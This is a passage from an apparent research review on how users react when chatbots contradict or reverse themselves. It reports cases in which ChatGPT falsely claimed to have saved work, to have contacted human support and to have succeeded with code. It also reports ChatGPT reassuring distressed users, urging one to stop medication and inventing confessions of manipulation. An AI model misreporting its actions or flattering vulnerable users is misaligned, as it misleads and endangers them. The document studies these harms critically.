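All three corrections reduced the false belief by about the same amount. But people trusted Drew significantly more, and thought it was more expert, when it had corrected itself (d between 0.59 and 0.64).

The design of Sen and Lee's study does not fully support their conclusion that self-correction repairs an error without damaging credibility. Participants rated Drew only after the correction, and nobody talked to a version that made no mistake, so self-correction may have preserved trust or may only have reduced it less than having someone else expose the error. The reported statistics also imply that the main analysis covered about 102 of the 120 participants, and the paper does not explain the difference.

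In their written comments, people readily inferred motives. Many who saw Drew correct itself took this as honesty, and one wrote that it showed "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". In fact, the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had not learned or updated anything. Someone who heard about the error from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie.

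People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction (a correlation of 0.38), while in the other two groups the correlation was close to zero. A correction may therefore influence users more when they have confided in the chatbot. The evidence is weak, since the difference from the Dr. Kerry group was barely significant (p = .045).

The study measured trust and belief but not confusion or distress, and its correction was very gentle. Drew gave evidence for the correction, which was about the iron content of spinach, and nobody had made plans based on the original claim. The surveyor had already drafted a letter to a university when he received the retraction, which came without evidence.

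### Errors that users never discover

Drew's users learned of the error because the experiment revealed it, but in ordinary use people may never find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

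The assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
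|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

In the first experiment, about 40 per cent of students would have switched answers by chance, because the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, an assistant that had previously been right persuaded 67 per cent of students, while one that had been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

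Trust in these assistants started high and fell when people learned of errors. In the first experiment, though, an assistant persuaded most students even when they knew it had been wrong four times. Fluent argument may be part of the reason, since assistants that conversed persuaded 42 per cent of students in the third experiment, compared with 17 per cent for a bare statement of the recommended answer. Students without feedback followed the always-wrong and always-right assistants equally, even though they rated the always-wrong one as incorrect more often.

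In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave people feedback on the advice and compared AI advisers with human ones. In the last conversation, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90 per cent of people, and one with a mixed record persuaded 55 per cent. Human advisers persuaded 51 per cent with a perfect record and 45 per cent with a mixed one, which was not a significant difference. People can therefore hold errors against an AI, provided someone points them out.

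Jones and colleagues measured persuasion, confidence, accuracy and opinions of the adviser, but they did not ask whether the errors upset anyone. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about chatbots' false statements, comes slightly closer to measuring distress. In it, 31 per cent of participants described a significant loss of trust, 49 per cent described no change in trust, and 9 per cent described an emotional reaction. Some had not known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example.

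### Being wrong and being inconsistent

These studies concern errors, and a chatbot can be wrong without contradicting itself. The always-wrong assistant was hard to catch partly because it could defend each false answer throughout. When a chatbot contradicts itself, the user learns that at least one of its answers is wrong, even without outside information.

If a chatbot answers the same set of yes-or-no questions twice and contradicts itself on 20 per cent of them, half of its contradictory answers must be wrong, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 90 per cent. If it never contradicts itself, its accuracy could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Jones and colleagues mention self-contradiction as a clue that people might use when they get no feedback, but they did not test this.

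One experiment suggests that people treat self-contradiction as a sign that a chatbot may be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared replies from a fictional AI called Theta. Adding an explanation made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or absent.

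In this setting, inconsistency helped people. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency. The researchers had not inserted these at random, so the three replies may have differed from the others in other ways. Each contradiction also appeared within a single reply, so nobody had to give up a belief they had held for weeks. Kim and colleagues measured reliance, accuracy and confidence, but not confusion or distress.

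Consistency can reassure people more than it should, because repeated answers from one chatbot should count as a single opinion. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes a study in which people saw several answers to the same question. Five participants asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. The replies varied in structure and focus but gave the same main answer, and some participants said their trust had not fallen. One thought that ten identical responses pointed to a reliable source, and another would no longer have checked Google.

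The closest any experiment comes to recording a reaction to a chatbot's reversal is one participant's remark in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment with a chatbot that supported their view, opposed it or gave arguments on both sides. The opposing chatbot changed the most minds, with 59 per cent of its users shifting their position, compared with 31 per cent of those who heard both sides. It was also the least trusted, averaging 4.56 out of 7, against 5.17 for the supportive chatbot and 5.49 for the balanced one.

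Two of the 27 people who used the opposing chatbot noticed that it changed its opinions. One of them found it unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Song and colleagues attribute such changes to the design, since a chatbot that must always disagree has to switch sides whenever the user does. But this participant said the chatbot adopted her opinion, which looks more like the ordinary tendency of chatbots to back down when challenged.

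She trusted the chatbot less, and nothing in her remark suggests that she doubted herself. This is one remark, from someone with little at stake in the topic. The researchers did not vary how consistent the chatbots were, so average trust may have been lower only because the chatbots disagreed with participants. The researchers measured trust, opinion change and conversation quality, but not distress.

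None of these studies covers a chatbot that changes its explanation of its own conduct. Some participants credited Drew with honesty, which suggests that people may take a first explanation at face value. No one appears to have studied how people react to a second explanation that is incompatible with the first.

### How users describe contradictions

People who post about chatbots online often treat inconsistency as a sign of sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments posted on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025. Users spotted sycophancy by noticing stock praise, testing ChatGPT on subjects they knew well, and comparing its replies with other chatbots or books. Some asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed.

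One user said ChatGPT would answer a question about dental care, medicine or cars one way and then give the opposite answer the next time. The user concluded that ChatGPT was built to agree with people and had stopped trusting it. Others who noticed sycophancy changed their settings, skipped the compliments or moved to another chatbot, and a few stopped confiding in AI altogether. Most of these users blamed the chatbot, as did the participant who distrusted the opposing chatbot.

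Another post describes something much closer to distress. ChatGPT's praise had convinced the user that a project would succeed, but the user lost that confidence after learning that others regarded the flattery as deliberate design. The user felt foolish, abandoned the project and could no longer tell what was real. This fits the idea that losing a flattering belief can hurt more than holding it, although in this account ChatGPT did not withdraw its praise.

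The researchers estimated from keywords that about 9.5 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, 10 per cent was positive about it and 1.3 per cent concerned lost trust. These figures do not apply to chatbot users in general, because the researchers found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They recorded complaints and feelings but did not measure confusion or distress, and they paraphrased every quotation to protect the writers' privacy.

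### Labels for confusion in transcripts

Transcripts can show contradictions that users never complain about. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) developed a way to train simulated users to behave like the real users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot. To test whether simulated users exposed the same faults in Ash as real users did, the researchers had a model label Ash's messages using more than 35 categories of problem.

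One of the six groups of categories, "User Confusion", includes invented information about the user, confusing wording and "Chatbot contradicts itself". The last applies when the chatbot's statements or suggestions directly conflict in meaning, tone or advice, and the conflict cannot reasonably pass as exploring different perspectives. Sycophancy is a separate category, under "User Losing Trust".

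The contradiction label belongs to the "User Confusion" group, but it describes what the chatbot wrote. The judge labels a message as invented information only if the user objects, and counts a conversation as circular only if the user shows frustration. The definition of a contradiction doesn't require any reaction from the user, so the judge could apply the label even if the user didn't notice the contradiction or didn't care.

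The judge, GPT-5, is also unreliable. In 100 real sessions, it flagged 93 problems of all kinds, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45.2 per cent of them. It missed 14.3 per cent of the 49 problems the reviewer found. The missed problems tended to develop over many turns, such as conversations that gradually go in circles. Contradictions between distant messages may be equally easy to miss, though the published check does not test them separately.

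In one comparison of several versions of the chatbot, the judge flagged between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of messages to real users. That range covers every kind of problem, so it does not measure how common contradictions are. The labels are better suited to comparing versions than to estimating how many users feel confused.

A second set of labels in the same project describes the user's messages, including requests for clarity and signs of disengagement. Researchers could combine the two sets to count how often users ask for clarification just after a contradiction. This count would miss any confusion that users don't express, so researchers would have to ask them about it.

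### When an update changes a familiar chatbot

Many users reacted strongly when a company changed a chatbot they were attached to. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) examined Reddit posts from before and after the company removed erotic role-play from Replika, a companion app. Afterwards, users wrote more about sadness and mental health problems, and some mourned their companion as if it had died. They also expressed anger and disgust at the company and mentioned refunds more often.

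People reacted similarly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a study in which De Freitas and colleagues examined this change and the one at Replika, using 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. After both updates, people expressed more negative feelings, wrote more about loss and wanted the old version back. The same article describes a preprint in which Do and colleagues found immediate increases in anxiety, stress, grief and suicide-related expression after such disruptions.

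Of the research on changed chatbots, these findings relate most closely to distress, but they do not isolate the effect of contradiction. The article proposes that users form a picture of who their chatbot is. If an update changes several of its most characteristic features at once, they may conclude that the original companion is gone, and grieve. A chatbot can change in this way without contradicting itself, for example by becoming colder overnight.

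Users' comments mostly fit this explanation. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user who called the chatbot Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments from a Japanese user who reported crying all morning over the loss of a warm friend and an English-speaking user who complained that the new version "sometimes contradicts itself". The second comment is about poor reasoning and expresses no grief. Both are selected examples, so they cannot show which complaint was more common.

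Reactions to the Replika and GPT-4o updates also provide little evidence about people who were not attached to the chatbots. Those who post after an update may be the most upset, and a campaign to restore a model encourages strong language. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that the campaign for GPT-4o was intense enough for OpenAI to restore it temporarily for paying users. Researchers can date the change precisely, but they cannot separate the effects of the new model's behaviour from those of the public argument about it.

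A chatbot that reverses itself in a long conversation could plausibly distress the user, but no controlled study appears to have tested this. The experiments measured trust, beliefs and decisions over a few minutes, and the research on updates measured distress but did not vary whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

### The comparison with gaslighting

Some users call a chatbot's denials gaslighting, and at least one complaint uses the phrase "epistemic gaslighting". *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports cases in which ChatGPT blamed users for its own errors. One user wrote that, when challenged, ChatGPT apologised that the user had misunderstood. Another said that it twisted their words, repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line and admitted its mistake only after they had checked with Gemini. The paper's posts come from the same Reddit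 collection as the sycophancy study, so they are not independent evidence.

The word "gaslighting" comes from the 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband deliberately tries to make his wife believe she is going mad. If gaslighting requires intent, most chatbot reversals are not gaslighting. Random word choice, lost context and a tendency to back down can all cause reversals without any plan to make users doubt their own minds. Requiring intent separates manipulation from error and reserves a serious accusation for those who deserve it.

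But users cannot observe intent. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely reasons why the always-wrong assistant had misled them. In fact, the researchers had instructed it to do so. The people who build or instruct a chatbot can therefore intend to mislead users even if the chatbot itself has no intent. A definition based on intent also does not protect someone whose confidence a careless product has worn down.

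*Agents of Chaos* (2026) connects gaslighting with epistemic injustice, in which social power affects whose word people believe. Gaslighting can leave people persistently confused and unable to trust their own experience, and their loss of credibility makes the harm harder to explain to others. This is partly why a denial can be so damaging to someone whose word counts for less.

A chatbot has some of a gaslighter's power if an isolated user regards it as wiser than themselves. The company can also change it without warning. Yet the user can usually reread the conversation, show it to someone else or leave. Chatbots also often give way when challenged, whereas a gaslighter keeps insisting. *Agents of Chaos* raises the possibility that AI agents could themselves be exposed to manipulation resembling gaslighting, so the balance of power is uncertain.

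A third approach is to judge a chatbot's replies by their effect on the user. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, a counsellor facilitates gaslighting if it reinforces a distortion that the user introduced, adding to the confusion or emotional pressure. It enables gaslighting if it leaves a manipulative account unchallenged. Neither definition mentions intent, so engineers can look for such replies in a transcript without guessing at motives. Leaving intent out is also useful because a user who doubts their memory needs help whether or not anyone meant to cause the doubt.

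Definitions of gaslighting based on effect can become very broad. They can include even sycophancy, although it supports the user's view rather than undermining it as a denial does. An honest correction could also count under a test that looked only at self-doubt, because it may leave someone unsure of their own judgement.

The comparison is most useful when a chatbot denies words that are in the transcript or wrongly blames the user for misreading them. Even then, researchers would learn more by recording the denial and the user's self-doubt separately, because nobody has yet measured how often such denials lead to self-doubt. The word fits the surveyor's case poorly because his chatbot admitted that it had praised him and took the blame, though he couldn't tell whether its explanation was true.

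## Individual complaints and cases involving false assurance and reversal

A ChatGPT user in their thirties in Washington complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that, on 11 April 2025, the chatbot reassured them for almost an hour and then took the reassurance back. The complaint appears in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, along with others it obtained through a freedom of information request.

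### An hour of assurance in Washington

The user described a conversation of about 57 minutes and 71 exchanges in which they asked ChatGPT to confirm that their sense of reality was sound. ChatGPT repeatedly replied that they were not hallucinating, that their reasoning was accurate and that its own earlier statements were true.

Later in the same session, ChatGPT wrote that these assurances might have been hallucinations (false statements generated by a chatbot), and that it could not have validated anything because it had no persistent memory. It also recast what it had confirmed as emotional, metaphorical or simulated. The user reported derealisation, distrust of their own thinking and "post-recursion trauma symptoms", which is not a recognised medical term.

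ChatGPT had withdrawn its assurance that the user was not hallucinating, though it had not said that they were. But the user had been worried enough to ask in the first place, and a frightened person could easily take the withdrawal as a sign that something was wrong with their mind.

The reason ChatGPT gave was also poor. It did not need memory of other conversations to assess a claim in this one, and the earlier messages were probably still in its context. The assurance was unsupported from the first reply because a chatbot can't observe whether somebody is hallucinating. If the user's account is right, the retraction made the conversation more accurate but left them feeling worse.

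Nobody has verified that account. The FTC removed identifying details before releasing the complaint, so Gizmodo could not check it, and OpenAI did not reply to the site's request for comment. The complaint gives 71 as both the total number of exchanges and the number over which ChatGPT affirmed the user, which leaves none for the reversal. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT reversed itself in one message or gradually over many.

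ChatGPT most likely wrote some or all of the complaint, perhaps after the user asked it to analyse what it had done. The complaint has headings such as "Event Specifications", refers to the user's "meta-structure", and ends by calling itself "admissible testimony from within the system itself". If ChatGPT did write it, the chatbot may also have produced the list of symptoms and the label "epistemic gaslighting", which the complaint attributes to unnamed clinical literature.

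The distress may still have been real, since people often describe their feelings in words they picked up elsewhere. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its users will also tend to agree that it has harmed them. The complaint is therefore better evidence that the user was upset than that the reversal caused the distress.

### Promises of help in Pennsylvania

About a week earlier, between 3 and 5 April, a ChatGPT subscriber in Pennsylvania spent many hours writing about past trauma and chronic illness. When they asked ChatGPT to compile and save the work, it told them several times that it had. It also said that it had passed the problem to human support staff and was contacting them every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming.

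ChatGPT later said that it had contacted nobody and saved nothing. When the user asked for the text back, they got mostly blank documents, fragments and rewritten versions. They reported that their blood pressure, already a medical problem, had risen to dangerous levels, and that the episode repeated patterns of past abuse and medical neglect. They said they had been "gaslit".

Sycophancy in the usual sense plays little part here. ChatGPT was presumably telling the user what they hoped to hear, but it did so by claiming to have taken actions it had not taken, rather than by endorsing a dubious belief. Unlike the reversal in Washington, this one was a correction, and the user needed it much sooner. They had already told ChatGPT that their blood pressure was rising while they waited, so at least some of the distress came from the false assurance, before any contradiction.

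ChatGPT's admission that it had not saved the files can be checked, and the blank documents support it. ChatGPT also said that it had knowingly misled the user because it was programmed to put the brand before customers' well-being. This claim about motive is unsupported. It matched what an angry customer might already suspect, so it could have been another case of agreeing with the user.

### Admissions as evidence against the company

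Other people have cited such admissions in complaints to the FTC. In February 2025, a self-described independent researcher reported that ChatGPT had admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive. In a complaint from the FTC file published by FedScoop, a subscriber wrote that ChatGPT had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings. After the subscriber accidentally deleted their account, OpenAI declined to restore it, and the subscriber suspected that the company wanted to keep the evidence from them.

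Another complainant in the file believed that OpenAI had stolen their ideas, and wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed the theft". But the versions came from one company and were presumably answering the same accusation from the same person, so their agreement is weak evidence. A chatbot's statements can't establish whether OpenAI mishandled these people's data, but they can make a suspicious user more certain that it did.

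### Allan Brooks and the 50 reality checks

The case of Allan Brooks is much better documented, because he gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's analysis. Brooks, then 47, was a corporate recruiter who lived outside Toronto and had no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He then spent 300 hours over 21 days talking with it, writing 90,000 words and receiving more than a million.

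ChatGPT's first answers were accurate. Then Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, regards that reply as the turning point. By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

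Over the following days, ChatGPT helped Brooks develop a theory in which numbers emerge over time, and told him the theory could be used to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. ChatGPT had first written real programs to test this, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper and was not persuaded. Brooks had not finished high school and could not see what was wrong with them.

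He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers wrote for his lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduces some of the replies with dates. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 13 May, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. It said no and cited his struggles with the code as proof that the work was real.

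On 19 May, he wrote that his brother thought he was manic. ChatGPT told him that he was neither manic nor delusional, and listed his requests for verification and expert opinion among its reasons. It also explained away his brother's opinion, one of the few independent ones he had, by saying that his brother had not followed the work from the start.

At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks warned government agencies and security specialists about his discovery. The only reply came from a mathematician who asked for proof. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings and told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". Brooks was frightened enough to tell a friend to forget everything. He was also skipping meals, sleeping less and using more cannabis, so his condition was worsening well before he stopped believing in the discovery.

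Brooks then asked ChatGPT whether the discoveries might be a hallucination, and it insisted that the work was sound. He described them to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. When he told ChatGPT this, it defended the theory at first and conceded only after a long exchange.

The first effective contradiction therefore came from outside the conversation, and ChatGPT then reversed itself. Gemini seems to have had an advantage because it received the whole story at once, in a first message. When the journalists gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 short excerpts from the middle of the conversation, both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had.

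On 24 May, ChatGPT told Brooks that none of it had been real, "not even a little", and that he had been through trauma. In another message, it said it had reinforced a convincing narrative because it was trained to follow logic and structure. The transcript shows that it did reinforce the narrative, but its explanation of why is unsupported. These replies also validated Brooks's anger as fully as earlier ones had validated his theory.

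ChatGPT remained unreliable after the confession. When Brooks asked it to report what had happened, it replied that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's safety teams for human review. His lawyers say OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger such a review through ChatGPT. The messages closely resemble the promises described in the Pennsylvania complaint, which makes that unverified account more believable.

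Brooks called the realisation "totally devastating" and told ChatGPT that the experience had made his mental health 2,000 times worse. According to the Times analysis in DT Next, this was the first time in three weeks that ChatGPT recognised his distress. It suggested professional help and gave him details of a crisis line.

### What the transcript shows about Brooks

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, also analysed the transcript, using automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed. Tech Justice Law Project reproduces his results for one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT:

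| What the classifier looked for | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user was unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Excessive validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

The rates varied between conversations, so these figures do not describe the whole three weeks. The classifiers are AI models and can mislabel messages. They also measure only agreement, not how often ChatGPT contradicted itself or how its replies affected Brooks.

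Clinicians disagreed about Brooks's condition. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of "a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks's therapist, whom he first saw in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Both could have judged their evidence correctly, since Vasan read the messages without examining Brooks and the therapist met him only after his belief had collapsed. Brooks held false beliefs, but it is unsettled whether he was ill.

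OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working on how ChatGPT handles role play and improving the model's behaviour with advice from mental health experts. That same week, it announced reminders to take breaks and better detection of distress. One of its support agents had already told Brooks by email that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". This supports his view that ChatGPT's protections failed, but a support agent's email is not an investigation and does not establish why.

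### Eugene Torres and the confession of manipulation

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), which reprints the opening of another New York Times article, describes how in May 2025 he began asking it about simulation theory, the idea that people live in a digital copy of the world run by a powerful computer.

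ChatGPT went from discussing the theory to telling Torres that it applied to him. It said that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up, in a passage quoted by Longreads (2025). It also called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged him to stop taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends, and that he did so. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that can itself make the world seem unreal.

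Torres was in the most danger while he still believed ChatGPT. He asked about an act that would have killed him, and the chatbot suggested that he would be safe if his belief was complete enough. He later said that it had almost killed him.

When Torres grew suspicious, ChatGPT replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." According to eWeek, it also claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. It had no apparent way to get this information from a conversation with Torres, so it probably invented the number. The confession replaced one dramatic story with another, in which Torres was the victim of a secret manipulator instead of a soul trapped in a simulation. ChatGPT also encouraged him to alert the New York Times.

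A reversal like this doesn't necessarily bring someone back to reality, since it can give them another mystery to pursue. Accounts of what followed differ. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the delusion lifted after Torres asked follow-up questions, but Chandra and colleagues cite him as someone who became suspicious and still continued to spiral. Both may be true if he recovered gradually.

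The newspaper cited transcripts for ChatGPT's replies, so what ChatGPT wrote is reasonably well established. The transcripts are much weaker evidence of how the replies affected him, and the reports depend mainly on his own account for that.

### The lawsuits

The Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, including Brooks's, as MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports. The two groups accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Brooks is suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

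On 3 February 2026, his case became part of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco proceeding in which one judge handles the early stages of related lawsuits together. The group began with twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, and by 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases.

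In coordinating the cases, the court did not find that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. One central issue is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that OpenAI calls it a service, which would shield the company from stricter product liability rules. The families reply that the harm came from deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

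The dated messages in Brooks's complaint are useful evidence, and they agree with the newspaper's analysis. The lawyers' claims about OpenAI's intentions and the cause of his crisis are allegations. Some of their supporting claims are wrong or weak. The lawyers attribute a finding about sycophancy and personal conflicts to "OpenAI's own research", but it comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

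The lawyers also present ChatGPT's confession under a heading stating that both ChatGPT and OpenAI acknowledged the manipulation. They infer from ChatGPT's list of what Brooks had suffered that the company knew about it. But ChatGPT could have drawn the list entirely from the conversation, without anybody at OpenAI reading it. A few paragraphs later, the lawyers rightly treat ChatGPT's promises of human review as false. They need separate evidence, such as internal documents, to show what the company knew.

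### When the distress came

In another complaint to the FTC, a user in Virginia in their early sixties wrote that over several weeks ChatGPT had told them about murder investigations, surveillance and plots to assassinate them. When they asked whether this was real, it either said yes or answered in poetic language that sounded like confirmation. Fearing for their life, they went without sleep for more than 24 hours.

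A user in Florida wrote that ChatGPT had seemed to offer intimacy and spiritual guidance, and that the experience was pleasant until they realised it was all synthetic. They said this realisation distressed them and made them question their perception, intuition and identity. They did not say that ChatGPT had reversed itself.

| Case | Reported while the assurances lasted | Reported after they failed |
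|---|---|---|
| Washington | Worry about hallucinating | Derealisation and distrust of own thinking |
| Pennsylvania | Rising blood pressure while waiting for help | A sense of deception and of reliving trauma |
| Virginia | Fear of assassination and lost sleep | A spiritual identity crisis |
| Florida | Emotional and spiritual absorption | Confusion and doubts about identity |
| Brooks | Fear of surveillance, missed meals and short sleep | Devastation, sadness and a sense of betrayal |

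The content of the belief seems to explain much of this pattern. A belief in assassins is frightening from the start, whereas a comforting relationship or a great discovery may hurt most when it proves false. Brooks suffered both while he believed in his discovery and after he stopped, because he had imagined spies along with it. He also lost the fortune he had expected and the companion he had named Lawrence, so hearing two incompatible statements can't fully explain his sadness.

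The Washington case comes closest to one in which the reversal itself caused the distress. Even there, the user lost the confirmation they badly wanted that their mind was sound. A chatbot that honestly declined to confirm this might also have upset them, though probably less than one that confirmed it for an hour and then reversed itself.

Events can also disprove a chatbot's assurance without the chatbot reversing itself. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that Micky Small, a writer, went to a beach in April 2025 to meet a supposed soulmate who never came. "I was flipping out," she said.

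### Other explanations for the distress

In all of these cases, a chatbot gave confident assurances it could not support, usually to someone who had asked directly whether they were true. The assurances may have harmed these users. It may also be that people who are already unwell or frightened ask for more reassurance and react more strongly when it fails.

Prior illness is hard to rule out, even in cases that reporters describe as starting without it. According to the passage in Longreads, Torres had no history of mental illness "that might cause breaks with" reality. eWeek shortened this to no prior history of mental illness, which is a much stronger claim, and Torres was taking anti-anxiety medication. The plaintiff in another lawsuit has bipolar disorder (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). The lack of a past diagnosis is also weak evidence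 of good health, because a first episode can come before any diagnosis.

However, illness is not needed to explain the belief itself in every case. Several of Brooks's friends also came to believe in his discovery. They heard about it mainly from him, and nobody has reported that they were manic. Their reaction suggests that ordinary people can accept such a story if it is exciting and technical enough. But the friends did not spend their nights talking to ChatGPT or go through a comparable collapse.

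Sleep loss could account for some of the worst symptoms. Brooks spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, an average of more than 14 hours a day, which left him little time to sleep, eat and work. Cannabis may also have contributed, as Vasan suggested, although Brooks said he had smoked it for decades without psychological problems. But a chatbot may itself contribute to sleep loss and drug use. Torres stopped taking his sleeping pills and took more ketamine after ChatGPT encouraged him to, and these changes may be how it harmed him.

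Some users also faced outside pressures. Brooks's lawyers describe a normal and self-sufficient life before May 2025, while the newspaper mentions a contentious divorce and the loss of his business. The Pennsylvania user was seriously ill and had recently been to an emergency room. Pressures like these can make a hopeful message more attractive and its failure harder to bear, but for most of the FTC complaints, outsiders don't know enough about the person's life to judge.

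After learning that a chatbot was wrong, a user may remember its replies as more sinister, or their own belief as firmer, than they were at the time. The FTC complainants wrote afterwards, and some wanted compensation. Statements made during an episode can also mislead when read in isolation. At one point Brooks told ChatGPT that he had never doubted it, but his transcript shows that he questioned it more than 50 times over the three weeks.

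The public cases are also a very unusual selection. In the year that Gizmodo examined, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT, at a time when about 700 million people used it each week. Many of the complaints were about matters such as cancelled subscriptions. Journalists found Brooks through a comment he posted on Reddit. The New York Times disclosed in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The transcripts remain good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but a user who gets two incompatible answers and isn't troubled by them has no reason to contact a newspaper, a lawyer or the FTC.

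## Chat logs, collected reports and patient records

The cases described so far reached journalists, lawyers and regulators one at a time. Researchers have since assembled larger collections from donated chat logs, a support group's survey and hospital records. These contain many delusions and many examples of chatbots agreeing with users, but very little about self-contradiction, mainly because nobody set out to count it.

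### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants responded to an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of mutual influence to these logs.

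The 4,761 conversations had a median length of 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. One person's log contains 31 per cent of all the messages. Nine logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light, and nine contain discussions of AI sentience. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something that can occur in a single message, such as praise from the chatbot. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they used a version of Gemini 3 as a judge. They gave it a description of each code, with examples, and it scored how well each message matched the description from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, except for the codes about violence and self-harm and a few others, which required at least 9.

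To check the judge, the researchers rated 560 items themselves, with three people on each, and compared the majority view with the judge's rating. The two matched on 77.9 per cent of the items. Two raters who said yes as often as these did, but at random, would agree about 49 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives (77.9 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49), or about 0.57. Moore and colleagues report it as 0.566. The human raters scored 0.613 among themselves on a related measure, so the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

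But most of the judge's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 items that the human majority rejected and missed only eight that the majority accepted. In the half of the sample that the researchers picked at random, it flagged 49 items and the human majority flagged 25. Its rates for the full logs are therefore probably too high, by an amount that varies between codes. The table gives the rates for six codes, averaged so that each of the 19 users counts equally.

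| What the judge looked for | Share of that party's messages | Flags in the check that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
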